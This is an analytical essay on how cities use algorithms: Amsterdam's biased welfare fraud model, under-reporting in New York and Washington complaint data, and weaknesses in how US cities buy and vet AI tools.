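In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to lead to a real problem. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The bias had reversed and now resembled the caseworkers' bias.

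The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, because more than half of the cases in the model's training data were problems. Raising it would have been an easy way to flag fewer people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to check, because they published the counts the city gave them. But the counts are not fully reliable, because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis.

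The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes in its methodology that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible. The register entry supports the second version, because it describes employees checking applications that the model had already labelled. An employee who knows that the model flagged an application is not judging it independently. The finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers therefore seems to come from comparing the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results, which involved different applicants.

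In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why small pilots miss group differences

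De Koning's uncertainty is to be expected from a pilot of this size. In the example with equal base rates, the model wrongly flagged 36 people in one group and 72 in the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A pilot with only 200 claimants in each group would have 180 people without a problem in each, and the model would wrongly flag about 7 and 14 of them. The gap would still be four percentage points, but with a margin of error of about five points either way. The city could not rule out that the model wrongly flagged both groups at the same rate, or that the true gap was twice as large.

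The rule of thumb for trial size also applies here: each group needs 16 × (s/d)² people, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the gap to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average rate. If the average rate is 6% and the gap is four points, each group needs about 560 people without a problem, or roughly 630 claimants.

Smaller gaps require far larger trials to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot of 800 men and 800 women wrongly flagged 40 men (5%) and 49 women (6.1%), a relative gap of 22% like the one in Amsterdam. That difference could easily be chance. A city would need about 7,000 people of each sex to detect a gap of this size reliably. Even if both rates were three times as high, the difference across 1,600 applications would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

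Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. Amsterdam gave the journalists results for eight groupings, including gender, nationality, parenthood and three age limits. If a city ran eight independent tests on a perfectly fair model, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three. The reversed bias in Amsterdam could therefore be partly chance, but it could also come from the reweighting or from a change in who applied.

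Bias against combinations of characteristics is even harder to detect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. If a city divides 1,600 applications by sex, nationality and parenthood, it gets eight groups averaging 200 applications, and the smallest minorities would have far fewer. A pilot that finds no significant difference between groups this small is weak evidence that the model treats them equally.

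The choice of measure also affects what a pilot can detect. Amsterdam needs results only for flagged applications to calculate its false positive share. To calculate a false positive rate, a city also needs to know how many of the people it did not flag had done nothing wrong, which it can estimate only by investigating a random sample of them. This would improve the evidence, but it would also mean investigating people whom nobody suspects.

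### The dispute over Amsterdam

People who favour careful trials think Amsterdam acted responsibly. It looked for bias, published unwelcome results, and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam's model ran for four years. De Koning said the aim was to "see if it was going to work". Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, told the journalists that progress requires trial and error, and that some mistakes have to be accepted.

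De Zwart drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea", because it judged people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. Applicants for social assistance also have little choice about taking part. *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Jonk and Iren, 2021) found that four of the eight Dutch municipal organisations it studied had started data science pilots to get acquainted with the technology rather than to get results. Such pilots were common in welfare, so governments often practised on people with little money to absorb a mistake.

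This objection would remain even if errors were distributed fairly. Everyone a welfare model scores is applying for or receiving welfare, so equalising errors between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants only redistributes the burden among people who are already poor. Dutch law also considers more than whether groups have equal rates. A practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group must have a legitimate aim and use means that are suitable, proportionate and the least intrusive available. Weerts (2026) argues in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that fairness measures can never replace this judgment, which depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can effectively challenge a decision.

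The Participation Council's complaint about proportionality was close to this legal test, and the complaint is stronger when fraud is rare. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and a model has group A's error rates from the example, it will flag 21 fraudulent applications and 39 honest ones. Smart Check also looked for innocent mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags may have been wrong.

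The best reply to the critics is that Amsterdam dropped the model and went back to caseworkers, whose selections the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process" with its own bias. Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

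Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always maintained that caseworkers discriminate. Their bias is a reason to change how they select applications, but it does not prove that a model is the right fix. The city could have two caseworkers independently screen a sample of applications and examine where they disagree. Smart Check's most useful result may have been that it led the city to measure bias in its own caseworkers' decisions.

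Amsterdam's experience supports careful testing more than live trials. The city had already tested the original model on real applications without consequences for anyone. Repeating that test on new applications after reweighting the data would probably have revealed both the excess flags and the reversed bias before any applicant faced an investigation. Running it for longer would also have provided a larger sample. The test would have taken investigators' time and still used applicants' personal data, so it would not have satisfied the Participation Council.

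An independent commission that examined Rotterdam's model took a position between the two sides. It would allow cities to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, according to *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). It rejected inputs such as postcode, gender, literacy and number of children, but accepted age, which Amsterdam's Participation Council had called discriminatory. The commission considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain, and wanted cities to combine algorithmic selection with random samples.

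The commission would give cities more freedom if the checks helped people correct their claims instead of treating them as suspects. The consequences of a wrong score depend on what staff do with it. In New York's child welfare system, for example, a high score from the model leads to a check on the investigator's work. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. If such a model wrongly flagged someone, the city might send an unnecessary letter. Overlooking people who needed the money would be more serious, so the city would have to compare how many eligible people it missed in each group.

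## Whether data from residents' complaints misdirect city services

Problems that a city overlooks are hard to count because they usually leave no record. Cities can't check every street tree and alley, so they rely on residents to report fallen branches and rats through 311. New York's system handles over 3 million requests a year, according to *Principles for Open Data Curation* (2025). If some neighbourhoods report problems sooner than others, they will get help sooner even when staff treat every request alike. A city that uses a model trained on those requests may then send inspectors to the same neighbourhoods again.

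### From a request to a repair

In New York, requests about street trees go to the Department of Parks and Recreation. According to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022), staff decide whether and when to send an inspector, giving priority to hazards, older requests and trees that several people have reported. The inspector rates the risk, and the department uses the rating to decide when to send a crew. Between June 2017 and June 2020, the department received 223,416 of these requests and inspected 63% of them. About half of inspections lead to a work order, according to slides by Garg.

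This order favours neighbourhoods that complain quickly and often. A cracked tree limb over a busy avenue might bring four calls on the first day, while a similar limb on a quiet street might bring only one call, a week later. The limb on the quiet street would then also rank lower because fewer people reported it.

A model can make the imbalance worse. Suppose 100 trees fall in each of two neighbourhoods, and residents report 80 in one and 40 in the other. A model that uses reports as a proxy for fallen trees will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If the city then sends more inspectors there, their findings will skew the next version of the model, as with Rotterdam's fraud investigations.

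### A rat model that worked only where people complained

Data-Smart City Solutions reported that Chicago's early models of rat populations relied on 311 requests. Analysts working for Washington, DC, tried to avoid the bias this can cause because they wanted to find infestations that nobody had reported (Casey, Wilson and Yokum, *A Cautionary Tail*, 2018). They left complaint history out of their model and used features that attract rats, such as old buildings, parks and alleys in poor condition. The model predicted whether inspectors answering a request would find burrows on that block.

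The model predicted well which new requests would lead inspectors to burrows. In autumn 2017, inspectors responding to these requests found burrows at 56% of the places the model had given a probability between 50% and 60%, and at 74% of those it had given a probability between 80% and 90%. The city then sent inspectors to 100 places chosen from the model's predictions rather than from complaints. They found burrows at 48% of the places in the lower range and 46% of those in the higher range, so a higher predicted probability did not mean a better chance of finding burrows there.

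Leaving out the complaint history had not removed the bias, because the training data still covered only blocks where someone had complained, fewer than 30% of the city's blocks. On a block with a complaint, somebody has probably seen a rat, so old buildings may be a good sign of burrows there and a poor one elsewhere.

The field test had weaknesses. Pest controllers answered the requests, while code enforcement inspectors made the 100 test visits. At the 25 places both teams visited, the pest controllers found burrows at 16 and the inspectors at 14, so the difference in staff probably explains only a little of the result. The test also left out blocks with a predicted probability below 50%, which the model may have been able to tell apart from the rest. The city's rodent team decided not to use the model for proactive inspections, according to The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict where to find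 rats?*. The team also thought that using it to rank complaints would not improve its work much.

A larger study of New York, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), found a similar problem. It combined 9.6 million resident reports with 1 million inspection ratings from 2021 to 2023, using only inspections that did not appear to follow a complaint. Its model also accounts for conditions in adjoining neighbourhoods. When the model was trained on reports alone, its predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding past inspection ratings raised the correlation to 0.53.

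When Balachandar and colleagues tested how well the models predicted future reports, the version trained on reports alone scored 0.54 and the combined version 0.24. A city that checked its model against next month's complaints would therefore choose the version that is worse at finding problems. The researchers tested both versions on past data and describe no use by the city.

### Counting repeat reports

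If one neighbourhood reports half as many fallen trees as another, it may have fewer fallen trees, or its residents may be less likely to report them. The number of reports alone doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues separated the two using repeat reports of the same incident. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and any further reports before the department inspects it indicate how readily people in that place report that kind of problem.

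The estimated reporting rate is the number of repeats divided by the number of days observed:

reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection

expected delay before the first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

Suppose a fallen branch in one neighbourhood gets 2 repeat reports in the 10 days before an inspector arrives. That is a rate of 0.2 a day, so the expected delay before the first report is 5 days. A similar branch in another neighbourhood gets 1 repeat report in 20 days, a rate of 0.05 a day, so the expected delay is 20 days. The second branch has probably been lying there much longer when the city hears of it, although both requests look equally new in the city's records.

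One branch is far too little evidence, so analysts add up the repeat reports and the days across many incidents of the same kind, including those with no repeats. If the first neighbourhood had another branch with no repeats in 10 days, its rate would fall to 2 repeats in 20 days, or 0.1 a day, and its expected delay would double to 10 days. Analysts must exclude each incident's first report because every incident in the data has one. Including it would give 3 reports in 10 days for one of the original branches and 2 in 20 for the other, shrinking the gap between their rates from fourfold to threefold.

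The calculation works only if people report the problem independently and at a steady average rate. Otherwise, the average wait for the first report will not match the average wait for the next one. If neighbours tell each other that someone has already called, the city will get few repeats even where the first call comes quickly. The method therefore suits potholes and fallen trees better than bed bugs in a flat. The city must also record which requests concern the same incident, and researchers must be able to remove repeat calls by the same person. New York's parks department gave the researchers anonymised caller details for this purpose.

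Liu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for the type of problem, the tree's size and condition, and its risk rating. Their main model also allows for incidents that could never get a second report, for example because staff have marked the tree as reported. They estimate that about two thirds of incidents are of this kind. Without this allowance, the estimated delays would probably be longer, but the relative differences were similar, so the comparisons between neighbourhoods are more reliable than the exact number of days.

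The researchers checked their predicted delays using incidents from Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020, because most of the damage happened at a known time. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the group averages had a correlation of 0.88 with the true delays. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. A city could reasonably use the estimates to compare neighbourhoods, but they are a weak guide to how long a particular tree has been down.

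### Delays in New York and Chicago

Some New York neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. The borough averages for a tree of average size differed by a factor of about two:

| Problem | Estimated delay in Manhattan | Estimated delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
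| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents reported problems faster in areas that were denser, had higher incomes, and had larger shares of graduates and white residents. Each of these associations was modest, and none comes close to explaining a twofold gap in reporting by itself. For example, reporting rates were about 6% higher where the share of white residents was one standard deviation higher.

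Neighbourhoods that reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree. A city that took a low number of requests as a sign of under-reporting could therefore have sent extra help to the wrong places.

Slow reporting also accounted for only part of the wait for repairs. For the most dangerous incidents, the median time from the estimated start of the problem to the repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Bronx residents reported these incidents quickly, but the department took a long time to deal with them, so better reporting would do little to shorten the wait there.

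In Chicago, Liu and colleagues studied about 949,000 requests to the transport and water departments between 2019 and 2022. Residents again reported urgent problems fastest, with open fire hydrants first, and reporting speed again varied widely between neighbourhoods. Density and the share of Black residents were linked to reporting speed in the same direction as in New York, but some other characteristics were not. A correction based only on New York's demographics could therefore misjudge Chicago's neighbourhoods.

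### Response-time targets for New York's trees

The work on reporting led to a second project with the parks department, on how quickly it should promise to respond. New York publishes a target response time for each type of request. The department's target is 14 days for inspecting a hazard and 8 days for illegal tree damage, yet it usually inspects hazards sooner. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) looked for targets that the department could meet with its existing inspectors and that would treat the boroughs more equally.

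The researchers simulated how the department would have handled its 2019 requests under thousands of policies. Each policy set each borough's share of inspections and the priority of each type of problem. The simulation counted each uninspected request as a 100-day wait. For example, if the department inspected 90% of a borough's hazards with a median wait of 2 days, the borough's score would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 11.8 days. The researchers then multiplied this score by a priority weight, 10 for hazards and 4 for pruning.

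They measured efficiency by adding up these weighted delays across the city, and equity by the gap between the best- and worst-served boroughs for each type of problem. The table gives both as percentages of the values for the department's actual inspections, so lower is better.

| Simulated policy | Weighted delay, 2019 | Gap between boroughs, 2019 | Weighted delay, 2022 | Gap between boroughs, 2022 |
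|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 80% | 83% | 66% | 62% |
| Most equitable | 90% | 43% | 72% | 53% |
| Balanced | 81% | 45% | 67% | 50% |

In 2019, the most equitable policy was about 13% less efficient than the most efficient one, but its equity gap was 48% smaller. The balanced policy achieved nearly all of that gain in equity while losing only about 1% of efficiency. When Liu and Garg applied the same policies to 2021, the "most equitable" one also had the lowest weighted delay. The trade-off between equity and efficiency therefore looks small over most of its range, and smaller than the difference between any of these policies and the department's actual practice.

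In many boroughs, the optimised policies let inspectors reach nearly all the hazards by skipping 80% to 90% of requests in some low-priority categories, such as pruning, a drawback that the totals partly hide. The department itself spread inspections more evenly across categories. Residents may not accept that ignoring their pruning requests is efficient. The efficiency gain would also largely disappear if the priority weights were almost equal.

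Liu and Garg measured delays from the first report, so their equitable policy equalises service only among problems that residents have already reported and does not account for under-reporting. The policy would cut Queens's share of inspections from 39.6% to 35.4%, although residents there report hazards at about half Manhattan's rate. Liu and Garg note that the estimated reporting delays could be added to the model, but these results do not include them.

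All of these gains come from simulations. The department has not finished redesigning its targets, and Liu and Garg state that their insights "have not been incorporated". Liu and colleagues report that their earlier study had more influence. Its estimates were informing the department's operational decisions, they write, but the specific changes they proposed were under active consideration.

### Newer work on housing complaints

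Tree problems are unusually easy to study because any passer-by can report them. A broken boiler may affect only the tenants of one building, who are likely to talk to each other. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore develops separate methods for estimating unreported heating and hot water problems in New York. According to the paper, most of the city's building inspections respond to complaints. A tenant who doesn't call may therefore never see an inspector. The paper's methods are research tools, not a system that the city runs.

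In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained software to sort complaints to New York's buildings department, for example into those to escalate and those to defer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. When the reward included equal treatment of richer and poorer areas, the program correctly escalated complaints at nearly equal rates across those areas but handled about 4% to 7% fewer complaints. These results come from historical and simulated data, and the researchers call the systems prototypes. One failed on data from a year not included in its training data. For lift complaints, the department's existing rule of thumb scored better than any of the trained programs.

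The paper's correction for under-reporting also seems to work backwards. It estimates a neighbourhood's tendency to report as 1 minus the share of its complaints that are duplicates, then divides the number of complaints by that figure. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10 broken boilers. In one, people report each boiler three times, which makes 30 complaints, 20 of them duplicates. The formula gives a reporting tendency of one third and an estimate of 90 problems. In the other, people report each boiler once, so the formula gives a tendency of 1 and an estimate of 10. The neighbourhood that complains more would appear to have nine times as many problems. Liu and colleagues' method instead treats repeat complaints as a sign of fast reporting.

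It is also unclear whether Aldridge and colleagues applied the correction, because they later describe it as the most important extension of their work. The near-equality they found may therefore hold only among people who complained. As with the welfare scores in Amsterdam, a fairness result depends on which people the measure includes.

### Choosing a remedy

Statistical correction is attractive because it uses records the city already has. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) applied one version to street flooding after Hurricane Ida in 2021. If nobody in an area reported a flood but people in all the neighbouring areas did, the model classed the area as probably flooded too. Using reports from roughly the first four hours, it predicted later reports better than simpler models and spread inspections more evenly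 across the population.

The researchers tested the approach on past data and checked its predictions against later reports because they had no record of the actual floods. A correct prediction of flooding would therefore have counted as wrong if nobody ever reported the flood. The approach may also work less well where several adjoining neighbourhoods report little, since none of them provides much evidence about the others.

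Proactive inspection avoids this problem because staff check places whether or not anyone has complained. Washington's 100 visits did not show that the rat model worked, but inspectors found burrows at 48 of the places, and residents had asked for help at only 25 of the 100 during the test. Inspectors answering complaints that autumn had a higher success rate, however, and proactive visits will make some people who have called wait longer. New York already inspects streets and some blocks for rats on a schedule, and Balachandar and colleagues' results suggest that these routine visits improve a model more than millions of complaints do. Complaints still helped when inspection data were scarce, especially for rats.

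Making reporting easier is the remedy with the least evidence. *Principles for Open Data Curation* attributes part of the steady growth in New York's 311 requests to the city's website and mobile app. But more requests don't necessarily narrow the gap in reporting, because an app may mostly help people who already know about 311 and expect the city to respond. Translation and outreach in areas with slow reporting would target the gap better, but Liu and colleagues warn that reporting depends on access and trust, which a city can't change quickly.

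The researchers think it may be easier to change what the department does after a report. Cutting inspection and repair delays to one day each in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island would bring their total wait for the most dangerous trees close to Brooklyn's, though not down to that of Manhattan, where people also report faster. Cutting these delays is probably the best place for a city with slow repairs to start, since it helps residents even if the estimates of under-reporting are wrong.

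### What a city with few staff can do

Most of this work comes from New York, which has unusual advantages. A city law requires agencies to publish their data, the parks department has its own data scientists, and researchers at Cornell Tech have worked with the department for years. The simulations of response times took months of computing time. A small government with a few employees and a spreadsheet of requests has none of this, so requiring it to correct for under-reporting before using 311 data could effectively ban it from using the data.

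The objection is strong against elaborate models but weaker against the repeat-report method, which in its simplest form only involves dividing one number by another. The method mainly requires staff to link duplicate requests and record inspection dates. The number of incidents matters more than computing power. To reliably detect that one neighbourhood reports problems twice as fast as another, a city would need about 50 repeat reports from the faster one and 25 from the slower one. New York's inspected incidents had about 0.4 repeats each, so at that rate a city would need roughly 180 similar incidents. A medium-sized city could collect that many in a year or two, but a borough of 6,000 people probably could not.

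More cities could run a field test. Washington's took four inspectors about six weeks alongside their other work, and it was enough to stop the city from relying on a model that had looked accurate before the test. The Lab @ DC's *Predictive Modeling* warns that a model built on call counts might send inspectors only to more privileged areas. A city that can't spare 100 visits for a test can still respond to complaints in the usual way, but it has no good reason to trust that a model trained on complaints will find problems nobody has reported.

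## Whether ordinary purchasing rules can govern AI

Washington's own analysts built its rat model, so they could test it in the field before the city relied on it. Most cities buy their AI tools or use free ones, and depend on a vendor for the model and often for the evidence that it works. People who want cities to build capacity first hope that skilled purchasing can make up for some of this dependence. That is hard to do through procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services, because cities apply largely the same rules to a chatbot as to pencils and school buses.

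### Interviews in seven cities

The most detailed evidence on how US cities buy AI comes from interviews that Johnson and colleagues held in 2023 and 2024 with 19 employees of seven cities. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers asked employees to describe a typical AI purchase from start to finish and how it differed from buying other technology. They then grouped the answers by theme and compared them with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates, where available.

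The sample has clear limits. The researchers began with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to contacts in three more. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and only three in cities under 200,000. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and none were police officers or social workers. When an IT manager complains that departments buy tools without asking, the study therefore lacks those departments' side. The researchers did not interview vendors or residents.

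The study is good evidence of how AI purchases can go wrong but weaker evidence of how often they do. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal competitive process. This is plausible because many tools are free or cheap, but the researchers did not count purchases.

### A full purchase from need to use

A full purchase starts when a department identifies a need. At this point the city can ask whether it needs AI at all, and some cities use a short statement of purpose to assess the risks before they have a vendor in mind.

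The city then publishes a call for proposals listing its requirements, and vendors answer in writing. The call is the easiest place to ask what data a model was trained on and how often it is wrong. Next, employees score the proposals. In one medium-sized city, ten evaluators gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as its project plan and the qualifications of its team, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. A question about accuracy affects the result only if it is on the score sheet and an evaluator can judge the answer.

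The contract sets the price, the length of the agreement and each side's duties. It can also specify who owns the data and who pays if a resident sues over bias. One city that had trouble reaching its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Some city councils vote on every contract, which gives residents a chance to object, while others leave approval to staff or a separate board. MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police commission had approved a new contract for licence plate readers before two councillors, including the council president, asked the council to take over the decision.

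Once a tool is in use, somebody has to check that it works. One city that bought gunshot detection got no performance results from the vendor and no advice on how to measure performance, so its employees developed their own measures.

### Purchases that skip steps

Most cities let staff make purchases below a set price, called a cost threshold, without a competitive process. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. That works for office chairs, but a generative AI pilot in one city cost only $5, and many chatbots are free. An IT director in another city said the department had little control over purchases below the threshold and often learned of them only afterwards.

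Donated tools can also bypass the purchasing process. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift", and other cities have received tools from foundations or university researchers.

A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which is called piggybacking. This saves a small purchasing office months of work, but the city usually accepts the existing terms. If the first government didn't ask for the right to audit a model, every government that joins its contract probably lacks that right too. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) examined more than 600 state AI contracts and found that over four fifths came through one shared purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint. Local governments can use such contracts as well, though these figures don't show how many do.

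Contracts can also start small and grow. Wong, Palmer and Wysong (2026), in *City Contracts*, audited service contracts in Berkeley, California, that began below the threshold for council approval and were later amended. These contracts grew by an average of $218,026 each without competition. The audit was not about AI, but a cheap AI pilot could grow in the same way, and the department might already depend on it by the time it became expensive.

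These gaps are not inevitable. One large city in the study sends "anything involving a company or vendor" through a central review, including donations.

### Two tools in one city

In a hypothetical city with a cost threshold of $25,000, the streets department wants to buy $400,000 software that predicts which roads will need repaving first. Meanwhile, a housing officer who is behind on notes starts using a free transcription tool to record interviews with families applying for emergency housing.

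| Step | Repaving software | Transcription tool |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The department describes what the software must do | The officer wants to save time |
| Call for proposals | Vendors answer questions about data and accuracy | None |
| Scoring | A committee compares vendors and watches demonstrations | None |
| Contract | Lawyers negotiate security, data ownership and liability | The officer clicks to accept the vendor's terms |
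| Approval | The council votes | None |
| Use | The department compares predictions with road surveys | Nobody else knows about the tool |

If the repaving software is wrong, the city resurfaces some roads too early and others too late. The transcription tool may send a family's account of debt, illness or violence to a company that keeps the recording and uses it to train models. The tool may also mistranscribe a sentence that later counts against the family. An IT director in the seven-city study described a similar case, in which an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent.

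Paying for the tool might not change much, because accounts for 50 housing officers at $20 a month each would cost $12,000 a year, still under the threshold. Although a tool's price is a fair guide to how much money the city could lose, it doesn't reliably indicate what could happen to the people whose data goes into the tool.

### What cities ask and what vendors answer

In some of the seven cities, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT. Other cities required every employee to request an IT review before buying software. These reviews typically covered security, ease of use and whether the product would work with existing systems. They seldom covered accuracy, because reviewers of ordinary software usually assume that it does what its programmers intended. A model can run as designed and still give wrong answers. One team that bought a chatbot service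 never asked the vendor about the risk that the chatbot would make things up.

Existing laws influenced which risks employees noticed. Cities with privacy programmes often gave AI work to their privacy staff. One of these staff members said the city asked vendors about consent and training data because of this background in privacy. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies were considerably more positive about AI for policing. The policies may have caused some of this difference, but cities that already worried about surveillance were also more likely to adopt such policies.

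Cities that asked good questions did not always get answers. Vendors refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to reveal whether they would train models on city data, often claiming that the information was proprietary. One drone vendor, however, was open about its product's limits, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of conditions where they were inaccurate. When vendors did report performance figures, one privacy manager was unsure how to judge them, asking, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

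A vendor's answers to a city's questions about AI need to affect whether the city buys the product. When a vendor told one IT leader that basic performance information was proprietary, the leader rejected the product because the council's policy made AI review a condition of approval. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

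### Signing before testing

Cities in the study had to sign contracts before they could use vendors' paywalled systems. Three employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared.

The longer a contract runs, the more this matters. Kim and Kesari put the average length of the state contracts at seven years. Over that time, the city comes to depend on the vendor's system and may be unable to export its data easily, which makes it hard to leave. This problem, called vendor lock-in, can also lead a government to repeat its mistakes. Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The state replaced it with another vendor's system under a ten-year, $78 million contract. According to Kim and Kesari, neither contract had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits.

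A buyer who discovers unfair errors after signing the contract has few ways to correct them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Fairness Theatre*. Using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, they built a model to predict which students might not finish their courses, then treated it as a vendor's product that they could not change. The six corrections they applied to its results moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the corrections helped groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions of them treated small groups as disadvantaged.

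This study covered one college and simulated the restrictions, and a different correction might have worked better. Amsterdam's developers could reweight the data used to train their welfare model, which a city that buys a finished model usually can't do. But that access didn't solve Amsterdam's problem either, so a right to change a model is useful only if the city can also test the result.

A city can reduce these risks by asking for a trial on its own past cases before it signs. For the repaving software, it could give each vendor road surveys up to 2022 and compare the predictions with the condition of the roads in 2025. If a vendor refused, the city would know it was buying without evidence, though the product might still be good. Kim and Kesari recommend the rule "no test, no renewal", which a city could apply by signing a short first contract and renewing it only after a satisfactory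 test.

### The GovAI Coalition's documents

San José's privacy staff found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data, and heard the same complaint from other governments. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on the problem. The resulting GovAI Coalition is a network of public agencies, unlike the program called GovAI that Thomasville's staff will use. By mid-2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition is becoming an independent nonprofit with help from a $150,000 grant.

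The GovAI Coalition offers two main documents for purchasing. Its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* is a form on which vendors describe a product's purpose, training data, performance and other features. Its vendor agreement is a contract addendum that requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix problems, and let the city monitor and audit performance. Most of the seven cities planned to adopt only the parts of these documents that mattered most to them.

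More than 300 public organisations use the FactSheet, but vendors often leave out the information buyers most need. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government. The sheets did best at explaining what a product was for, with 16 getting the top score. Only seven got the top score on training data, and 22 gave little or no relevant information about it. Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance.

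A vendor that did give a figure might write "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". That figure is almost useless unless the buyer knows which questions were in the test. An accuracy of 90% would be poor if most of them were about office opening hours, but it might be impressive if they were difficult questions about housing law, though the wrong answers could still do serious harm.

Vendors had several reasons for saying little. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so companies treat them partly as advertising and worry that competitors will read them. Public records laws make vendors cautious even in private correspondence with a city. Many also build their products on another company's model and don't know what data trained it. A stricter form could get vendors to disclose information they now withhold from the registry, but not training details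 they don't have.

These 39 sheets come from vendors willing to complete the form, so they may be more informative than sheets from the rest of the market would be. The researchers also took part in the coalition's work, which gave them good access but made them less independent. They did not measure whether the sheets changed any purchases. They recommend using the sheets to start a conversation with a vendor, and tests or independent audits to judge the product. A blank under "performance" is useful only if the city responds by asking for a test, rather than filing the sheet as proof that it has checked.

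Evidence on contract terms is thinner. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard legal language made up 77% of the provisions, transparency 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%. Only about 90 provisions dealt with fairness and accountability, fewer than one for every two contracts.

The percentages may make the contracts look worse than they are. A single clause giving the government the right to audit a model could be worth more than ten vague promises of fairness, and the "standard" category includes clauses on who pays for damages, which could matter a great deal after an AI error. The contracts are also from states, not cities, but they suggest that clauses like the coalition's were far from routine. No published study seems to have compared outcomes in cities that used the vendor agreement with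 those in cities that didn't.

### Reviewing every tool, whatever its price

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form or opens an IT ticket, and trained staff look at what it does and what could go wrong. Because the request triggers the review, it can cover free and donated tools. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), guidance by the same research team, recommends such a review for all AI tools regardless of cost. One city described in the guidance also keeps a list of approved tools that employees can use without another review.

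To keep the work manageable, reviewers sort requests by risk. The GovAI Coalition's handbook suggests asking how easily the people affected can opt out and how badly an error could hurt them. In the invented city, drivers can't opt out of the repaving software, but a mistake would do most of them little harm. Families who need emergency housing could hardly refuse to be recorded, and a leak or a misheard sentence could hurt them badly. The tool that records them would therefore get the full review even though it is free, while the $400,000 repaving software would get a lighter one.

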